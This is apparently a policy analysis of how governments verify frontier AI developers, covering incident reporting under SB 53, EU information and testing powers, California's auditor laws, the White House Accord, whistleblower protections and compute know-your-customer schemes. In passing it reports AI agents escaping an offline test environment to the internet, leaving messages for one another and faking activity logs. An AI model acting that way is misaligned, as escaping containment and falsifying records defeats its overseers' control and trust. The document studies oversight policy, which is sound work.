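GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. If SB 53 had required a report whenever a model reached the internet from a test or training run that was meant to be offline, nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents were being deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased. OpenAI dates the first such access to 26 May, and one of its teams noticed instances of it in late May. Counting from 26 May, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 29 May and a 15-day deadline on 10 June, a month before the break-in.

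OpenAI might still have missed the deadline. The team that saw the activity in May did not make its significance clear to the people who handled the security incident in July, and a company's lawyers can't report something they haven't been told about. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. A simple legal trigger would give companies a reason to adopt such rules before an incident, but one case can't show how well the rules would work.

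The breach also can't show how many reports the trigger would produce. Unplanned internet access may be rare, or it may happen every week in every large laboratory and almost always end harmlessly. The outside review doesn't help much, because METR and Redwood examined only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated. The evidence about what happened in May therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. And since OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, the breach provides little evidence about a developer that would prefer to keep quiet.

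A report in June might have led Cal OES to ask why agents had internet access in a test meant to be offline, and whether OpenAI should fix the problem before running more hacking tests. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to answer these questions.

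## Checking what companies disclose

A regulator that has only a company's own report can check whether the report is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true. Larkmoor, the invented developer, told California that experts read 35 percent of the AI-written changes to its training pipeline. Suppose an inspector picked 200 of these changes at random from the company's logs and found that experts had read 40 of them. If the reported share were right, the inspector would expect to find about 70, and would find 40 or fewer by chance in less than one in 100,000 such samples. The inspector would not need to understand the code, but would have to choose the sample, because the check would be worth very little if Larkmoor chose it.

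Sampling can expose a false number, but not a problem that the company has missed. OpenAI's tests had missed the flaws that let its agents escape in July. An honest report would have described the test environment as secure, and an auditor who compared the report with OpenAI's records would have agreed. To find the flaws, someone would have had to attack the environment or listen to the staff who had seen agents reach the internet in May.

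*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a robust requirement for outside checks, California may enforce SB 53 only against fairly egregious conduct. It cites Bommasani and colleagues on the need for independent verification.

### Requests for information

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine. The penalty for incomplete answers matters most, because the Commission can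 use it to punish the kind of vague answer that SB 53 does not clearly forbid.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, found the office very cooperative before August. He infers from the requests that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

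In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office had judged the documents insufficient.

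That sequence is the best evidence so far that a formal power helps even when companies cooperate voluntarily, since two cooperating companies had still not supplied what officials wanted. The Commission has not published the compulsory answers, so it is unknown whether they were any better. OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Act's exemption for testing before release puts part of the subject outside the Commission's authority.

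American offices have weaker tools. A company can decline to answer Cal OES unless the attorney general opens an investigation, and DIGIT can use New York's register only to find out whom to ask. Even the Commission has to know what to ask for, and an official who had never heard that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages would not have asked to see them.

### Testing the model directly

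Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can require access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer under Article 93 to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this testing, according to Mätzler.

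A government test would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Midas Project had no way to check OpenAI's claim that the model could not act alone over long periods. Officials with access to the model could have given it long tasks and measured how far it got. Completing them would have contradicted OpenAI's claim. Failure would have been less conclusive, since the model might have done better with different instructions or tools.

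Britain's AI Security Institute has been doing this work longer than the AI Office. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the institute has no legal right to such access, and a developer can refuse it or offer less time than it asked for. The Commission has that right, but if companies win the argument about internal models, the Commission may be unable to use it until a model is on the market. Neither body could learn from a model alone what share of the company's code changes people review.

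### California's auditors

Private auditors could check such facts, and Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising these organisations and the procedures for suspending them, so the first may be recognised after that date. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

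SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier, and SB 53 does not require an audit. The first compulsory demand for verifiers will come from Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, a year before California must have its register in place.

California companies may still want an audit for use in court. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an early draft, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and almost as strong a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Dropping the presumption removed the bill's main attraction for companies but probably made the remaining audits more honest.

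The company chooses its verifier and may pay it at "reasonable market rates", so long as the payment does not depend on the findings. SB 813 gives the verifier no right of access to models, logs or staff, so its access depends on its contract with the company. Under AB 1405, the auditor delivers its report to the company. Recognised verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their methods, their funding and changes to their application. Neither law would therefore require anyone to tell Cal OES if an auditor found that Larkmoor's experts read 20 percent of changes rather than 35.

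Committee amendments to AB 1405 further restricted the "revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the restrictions were later weakened. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Financial auditing has a stricter rule. Since 2002, an American accounting firm has been barred from auditing a listed company for a year if someone who worked on the audit leaves the firm to become the company's chief executive or finance chief.

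BSA, the software companies' trade association, objected to the whole scheme, while OpenAI supported both laws. BSA thought it premature for one state to create its own framework for verifiers, and preferred companies' internal programmes to third-party audits. It reasonably objected that auditors lack agreed standards, so two favourable reports may mean different things. But it also welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards. California now has a plan for deciding who is qualified to audit, but its plan for deciding what a developer must do to pass is much less developed.

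### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked for audits without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review reports from the internal and external teams (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that governments may later turn these steps into law.

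Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that the signatories would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have an interest in exposing one another's violations, but the accord does not give them access to one another's audits.

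On 3 December, the White House and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what went wrong in July. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee could therefore meet on time, a month after the company hired its auditor, without having received any findings.

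The accord does not name auditors or say who qualifies as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not defining independence or conflicts of interest, so that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai heads a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the examples are sound.

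### What happens when companies pay their auditors

The best evidence on this question comes from factory pollution in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. When the researchers had the emissions measured independently, the figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

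For about half of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements.

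| | White House Accord | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Gujarat after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No, a voluntary promise | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The regulator, at random |
| Who pays | The company | The company, at market rates | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | Whatever the contract allows | Visits to the plant to take readings |
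| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The company | The regulator |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody named | The state agency, which can remove it from the register | Technicians who repeat some readings |

Both American schemes resemble Gujarat's before the reform in that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An AI auditor's judgment about whether safeguards are adequate is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, so a lenient auditor is less likely to be caught. But a well-known AI evaluator has a reputation to lose, whereas Gujarat's auditors were competing for cheap, routine work.

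An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the inquiry into the July breach, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. METR still published its unwelcome finding about the faked activity logs, but OpenAI could have withheld the access, and few non-profits could have afforded to replace it.

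California could copy parts of the Gujarat reform fairly easily. New York already charges large developers for the cost of running DIGIT, and a similar levy in California could pay auditors. California could also send a second team to repeat a small sample of each auditor's tests. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because each company would need several qualified auditors to choose from, and some of them may already advise the company or its competitors.

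### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that nobody else would think to look for. Duball relays a report by the *New York Times*, which had seen company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had written down its procedures might never have read those emails.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem, but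 it does not list journalists or Cal OES. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Earlier versions had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The events of May seem to count against the narrower rule, which a company could defend by arguing that safety staff understand the evidence best and that broad protection invites leaks of trade secrets. The people who noticed OpenAI's agents on the internet were on a team that ran training, and an engineer on such a team might have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. Even a covered employee would have struggled to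 call the activity a catastrophic risk, given that Cal OES later decided the break-in itself did not have to be reported.

Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, which could include Cal OES. It offers less protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and many of the worrying events so far may be of that kind. New York's labour law covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state also has a portal where tech workers can send reports, but what happens next depends on whether someone with the right expertise reads them.

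In the EU, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other developers' models. EU law protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of the AI Act. However, most people who train frontier models work in the United States, where EU law is little help if their employer dismisses them.

### Testing "trust but verify"

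*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, defends the design of SB 53 and takes its title from the principle in the 2025 California Report. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim, and legislators use the results to write better rules. This avoids detailed requirements that may be obsolete within a year, and the public doesn't have to rely on companies' good intentions.

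The report concedes that California should go further than SB 53. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation on evaluation matters most, because the other two depend on verified information.

If Larkmoor's review figure were false, Cal OES could not demand the logs that would show it, no auditor would have to tell the state, and an engineer who knew might have no protection under SB 53. The attorney general could investigate, but would first need some reason to suspect the figure. For confidential reports at least, California has mostly enacted the "trust" part of "trust but verify." Verification works better for public documents, as the Midas Project's complaints showed.

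Defenders of the law can fairly answer that it is less than a year old and that a stricter version might not have passed. SB 1047 had stricter checks and never became law. Meanwhile, legislators risk treating unverified reports as evidence. If the state's first yearly summary contains no incidents, some will conclude that frontier models have been safe, even though the definition of an incident excludes every recorded escape.

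Verification also needs people who do not work for the companies, and there are few of them. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors. One has since moved to Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California Report, has moved to Anthropic. A member of the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* is now at OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report, and Cal OES badly needs such expertise. But they make the shortened job ban in AB 1405 look unwise, because someone auditing a frontier developer may well hope to work there next.

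Newsom's November recommendations include mandatory independent testing, which would mean companies could not refuse testing by California's verifiers. If the legislature adopts this, the Gujarat experiment suggests that the same bill should settle who assigns the testers, who pays them, and whether they report their findings directly to the state.

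## Reports on large training runs and from cloud providers

A developer that rents chips leaves a record of their use with its cloud provider. Larkmoor, the invented developer, can decide how much to tell California about its internal model L-9, but its cloud provider knows how many chips it used and for how long. An official could compare the provider's records with what Larkmoor disclosed.

Computing power is also the earliest available signal of a new model, because the developer must first buy or rent chips, house them and secure enough electricity. Few companies can supply all this at scale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was then enough for a large training run. Only a minority of those held AI chips. By March 2025, the leading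 system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study with the research group Epoch AI.

### How much warning a training run gives

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, it completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

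| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 (EU threshold) | Time to reach 10^26 (California threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |

An official who tracked only the total computation used so far would get little warning about runs on the largest clusters. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud firms set alerts at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. On 100,000 chips, the first alert would come about two weeks before the run reached 10^26 operations, and the second only six days before.

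Egan and Heim point out that cloud customers who want thousands of linked chips have to request them in advance and usually negotiate the price with a sales team. Requiring a report when the customer signs the contract could give officials weeks or months to ask how the developer will protect the weights and who will test the model. Officials would know the model's planned size, but not whether it would be dangerous.

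### The 2023 order and the rules that never took effect

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans and security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

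Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains. The lower figure reflected a concern that a fairly small specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon.

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed regular reports in a Federal Register notice (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to tell BIS whether it had under way, or planned for the next six months, any training run above 10^26 operations or any new cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company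 would have 30 days to answer them.

At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second has 100,000 chips, enough to finish a run at the 10^26-operation threshold in 29 days. A company with 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to finish the same run, and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

The six-month look-ahead was the best part of the proposal, because officials would have heard about most runs before they began. But suppose a company filed its report on 15 April, decided a week later to start a run on 100,000 chips, and finished in May. BIS would not have heard about it until 15 July. Requiring companies to report new plans within a few days would have prevented that delay with little extra work. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about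 333 hours each for 15 companies.

A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. The Commerce Department could also have cut off particular people or countries. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from a provider's wilful blindness. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, tied these duties to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity and to foreign users of American cloud services. The duties would not have applied to American developers renting from American providers.

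President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized either proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025. The rule's customer checks kept some legal basis because the proposal also relied on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but Commerce did not finalize them.

The survey of January 2024 is the only round of reports that BIS has described. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they were useful to officials. A president could probably demand such reports again without new legislation, because the Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on, allows the government to collect information for studies of the industries that support national defence. A company might object that its safety tests have little to do with such a study, but BIS argued in 2024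 that the armed forces cannot depend on models that behave unpredictably.

### What Washington requires now

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires an American company to report a large training run in the United States. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and that models qualify based on their cyber abilities rather than the amount of computation used to train them.

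The compulsory rules are about China. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS began to restrict this in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip licences for China.

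A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

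Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2023 order did, but only those with headquarters in the listed places.

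Licence applications will give BIS early notice of who wants to serve Chinese developers and on what scale, but they will not cover models that OpenAI or Google trains in the United States. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. BIS may therefore learn more about the chips American companies use in those countries than about the chips they use in the United States.

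Congress has considered a milder measure for cloud firms. The news agency IANS, in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), describes the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

### A know-your-customer rule, step by step

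Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim would apply the same principle to companies that sell large amounts of computing power, and would include American customers as well as foreign ones.

The process starts with a **threshold**, which Egan and Heim proposed setting at the amount of computation used to train the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing regularly. Cloud providers already count chip-hours to bill customers and can convert them into operations. Few customers should come close to the threshold by accident, because most use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or about as much as one.

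The **identity check** comes next. To rent 100,000 chips, Larkmoor would have to supply its incorporation papers, its directors' names, a general statement of purpose, and details of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. The provider would compare these with government registries. Egan and Heim add that such checks could stop a runaway AI system from renting chips for itself, since it would not be a legal entity. That worry was remote in 2023, but it's easier to take seriously after this year's breakouts.

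The provider would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. Larkmoor, with known American owners and an order of ordinary size, might never appear in a report. This approach suits a government looking for hostile customers, but a government that wants to know about every frontier training run should have providers report every customer above the threshold, which would still be a short list.

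The last step is **action**. A provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the check, and the government could order the provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Rental gives officials more control than export licensing because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

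Egan and Heim cite banking as a warning about enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, splitting large cash payments into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit.

### What a provider can see

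| Question | What the provider knows without inspecting the work |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, payment details and declared owners, though a shell company may hide the real ones |
| How much is it using? | Type and number of chips, hours, network connections, and electricity if the provider runs the building |
| How large is the model's training run? | An upper limit only |
| Is it training a model or running one? | A guess from how the chips are linked and how data moves between them |
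| What can the model do? | Nothing |
| What data and safeguards is the customer using? | Nothing beyond what the customer says |

The computation a provider sold to a developer sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, but that limit can be far too high. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computation on the whole project as on the training itself, because it tries out ideas along the way. A customer that bought 3 × 10^26 operations might have trained one model with 10^26, or several smaller ones. Officials can still use the provider's record to catch a false report. If Larkmoor reported training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips from a single provider, and that provider had sold it only enough time for 10^26, one of the figures would be wrong. An understated figure would be harder to catch, because Larkmoor could say that it used the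 rest for experiments.

Providers could learn more by inspecting their customers' code and data, but many sell privacy as part of the service, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes inspection impossible. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers rely on billing records and cluster design, and ask the customer when something seems odd. This limit is sensible because a cloud firm is often also an AI developer, and a duty to inspect would give it a reason to read its competitors' work.

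### Developers with their own data centres

A reporting rule for cloud providers does not cover developers that train models in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. xAI likewise built Colossus for its own use. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Many of those companies use the supercomputers they own.

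Egan and Heim raise the possibility of requiring companies that train on their own hardware to monitor their use and keep records, which they think would probably need a new executive order. The 2024 BIS proposal took a simpler approach by requiring reports from anyone who trained a large enough model or held a large enough cluster. No outside cloud provider could confirm these companies' figures, but officials could compare them with chip sales and the site's electricity supply. Officials would be much more likely to miss an unusually large training run inside a known site than a 300-megawatt site itself, which is hard to hide from the local utility.

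### Work split between providers and countries

A developer might divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three cloud firms. Each would see 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below both a threshold of 10^26 and a first alert set at 50 percent of it. Some developers would do this to avoid notice, but it can also happen in ordinary business. By the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI had contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, among others.

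Training one model in several places at once used to be impractical because the chips must constantly exchange results. Large companies are overcoming this with fast private links, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would work together as a single system. Training over the ordinary internet is still done only on a small scale. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. But a developer that uses its providers one after another doesn't need a fast link. It can train with one firm for two weeks, copy the unfinished model to a second, and continue there.

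Egan and Heim would let cloud providers share information to find customers who split a training run between them. Competition law may restrict this, so they suggest official guidance and a cryptographic method that lets two firms identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Sharing would not help with a foreign provider that refused to take part. The November 2026 rule partly solves the problem for Chinese customers, because it covers American chips in data centres in other countries and counts linked centres together. A simpler approach would be to make developers report the total compute used for each model, wherever the work took place, as BIS proposed in 2024. A developer could then hide a split run only by lying, and any provider's records might expose the lie.

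### Models that need less computation

The slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites is a factor of three a year. At that rate, a government that set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023 would now have to lower it to about 3 × 10^24 to cover models with the same abilities.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly that amount. Its December 2024 technical report gives a figure of 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 116,000 chip-days. The model performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests, yet its training would have fallen below both the 2023 order's threshold and the EU's. The November 2026 limit is low enough to matter here, since 750 similar chips would take about five months to do the same training.

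Even a single company's best model may take less computation to train than the one before it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year, because it got better results from improving a smaller model after the initial training. Epoch expected the decrease to be temporary.

Lowering the threshold each year would bring in many more companies, most with models no better than those already on sale. Egan and Heim also see a case for raising it if society learns to cope with the risks. For early warning, it is probably better to keep the threshold near the largest current training runs. Officials would then know which developers were likely to reach a new ability first, and could use what they learned from them to prepare for the many others that would follow with less computing power. But a high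 threshold would give officials no notice of those later developers, one of which may have the weakest safeguards.

### Computation spent on running models

Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the running of finished models, which was reasonable in 2023. The omission matters more now that developers rely on extra computation when models run. If Larkmoor ran L-9 on 100,000 chips for 29 days at the same utilisation, the bill would be similar to that for a 10^26 training run. Yet no training threshold would apply, even if thousands of copies of L-9 had spent the month designing its successor.

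Training also accounts for less of a developer's computing than the thresholds suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to run models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments rather than the final training of released models.

The line between training a model and running it is unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so it is being run and trained at the same time. The 2024 proposal counted any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning, but it did not specify whether developers had to count the computation used to produce the answers. Leaving it out could bring the total counted for a very large run below 10^26 operations.

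A legislature could widen Kwon and Casper's threshold for running models in-house to cover a customer's total chip-hours, whatever their purpose. This would avoid arguments about what counts as training, but it would also apply to a company that was only running a popular chatbot. The cloud provider could report the customer's name and the number of chips, but an official would still have to ask the developer what the chips were being used for.

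## Regulating data centres, cloud firms and AI suppliers as critical infrastructure

Critical-infrastructure law applies to cloud providers themselves, whereas the reports they file describe their customers. Governments are now extending this law to the data centres that house AI chips and to some companies that sell AI services.

### What designation does in law

Designating a company as critical infrastructure puts it under a regulator's continuing supervision. The company's name, address and contacts go on an official register. It must protect its systems to a standard the regulator can assess, report failures and intrusions by a deadline, and let inspectors read its documents and visit its sites. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a typical example, applies to 11 sectors and requires operators to register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk programme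 that covers suppliers, staff and physical hazards.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* that such laws assume a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends, observe what it does and identify who is responsible for it. That assumption is reasonable for an electricity substation but less safe for an AI model that a utility uses through another company's software.

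Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does much less without a statute behind it. In September 2024 the UK government declared data centres "critical national infrastructure", alongside power and water. This gave operators a dedicated team of officials and better access to government help in an emergency, but it imposed no new duties, which Parliament is only now adding.

### Britain's rules for data centres

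Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) makes data centres an essential service under existing cybersecurity regulations. A UK government factsheet supports this change with the case of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust that spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs after the July 2022 heatwave caused its data centres to fail.

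As introduced, the Bill covers data centres with a rated IT load (the power their computing equipment can draw) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the data centre only for its own business. These thresholds are low for frontier AI. Ten megawatts supports about 6,700 chips at the ratio of power to chips in xAI's Colossus, and those chips would need about 14 months to complete 10^26 operations at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. Newer chips do more work per watt, so that time will shrink, but for now hardly any single British site could train a frontier model quickly without meeting the threshold.

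Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the operators. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre receives both. The operator must then identify the customers likely to be affected and keep them informed, so a frontier developer renting space in a data centre would also learn of a break-in there. The most serious breaches could cost an operator £17 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

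The definition of a reportable incident is unusually wide. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that, as the Bill stood in August, a "data centre incident" included an event that "could have had" a significant impact. Operators would therefore have to report near misses, which none of the American frontier AI laws requires. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words and limiting the general definition of an incident to events likely to cause harm, rather than those capable of causing it. Her version would be easier for operators to apply and would spare Ofcom many trivial reports, but it would also exclude intrusions that operators stopped before they caused harm.

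The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that even after that, most duties would start only when ministers pass further regulations and publish codes of practice. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a committee of peers warned in November that the legislation falls short and that regulators need the resources to enforce it.

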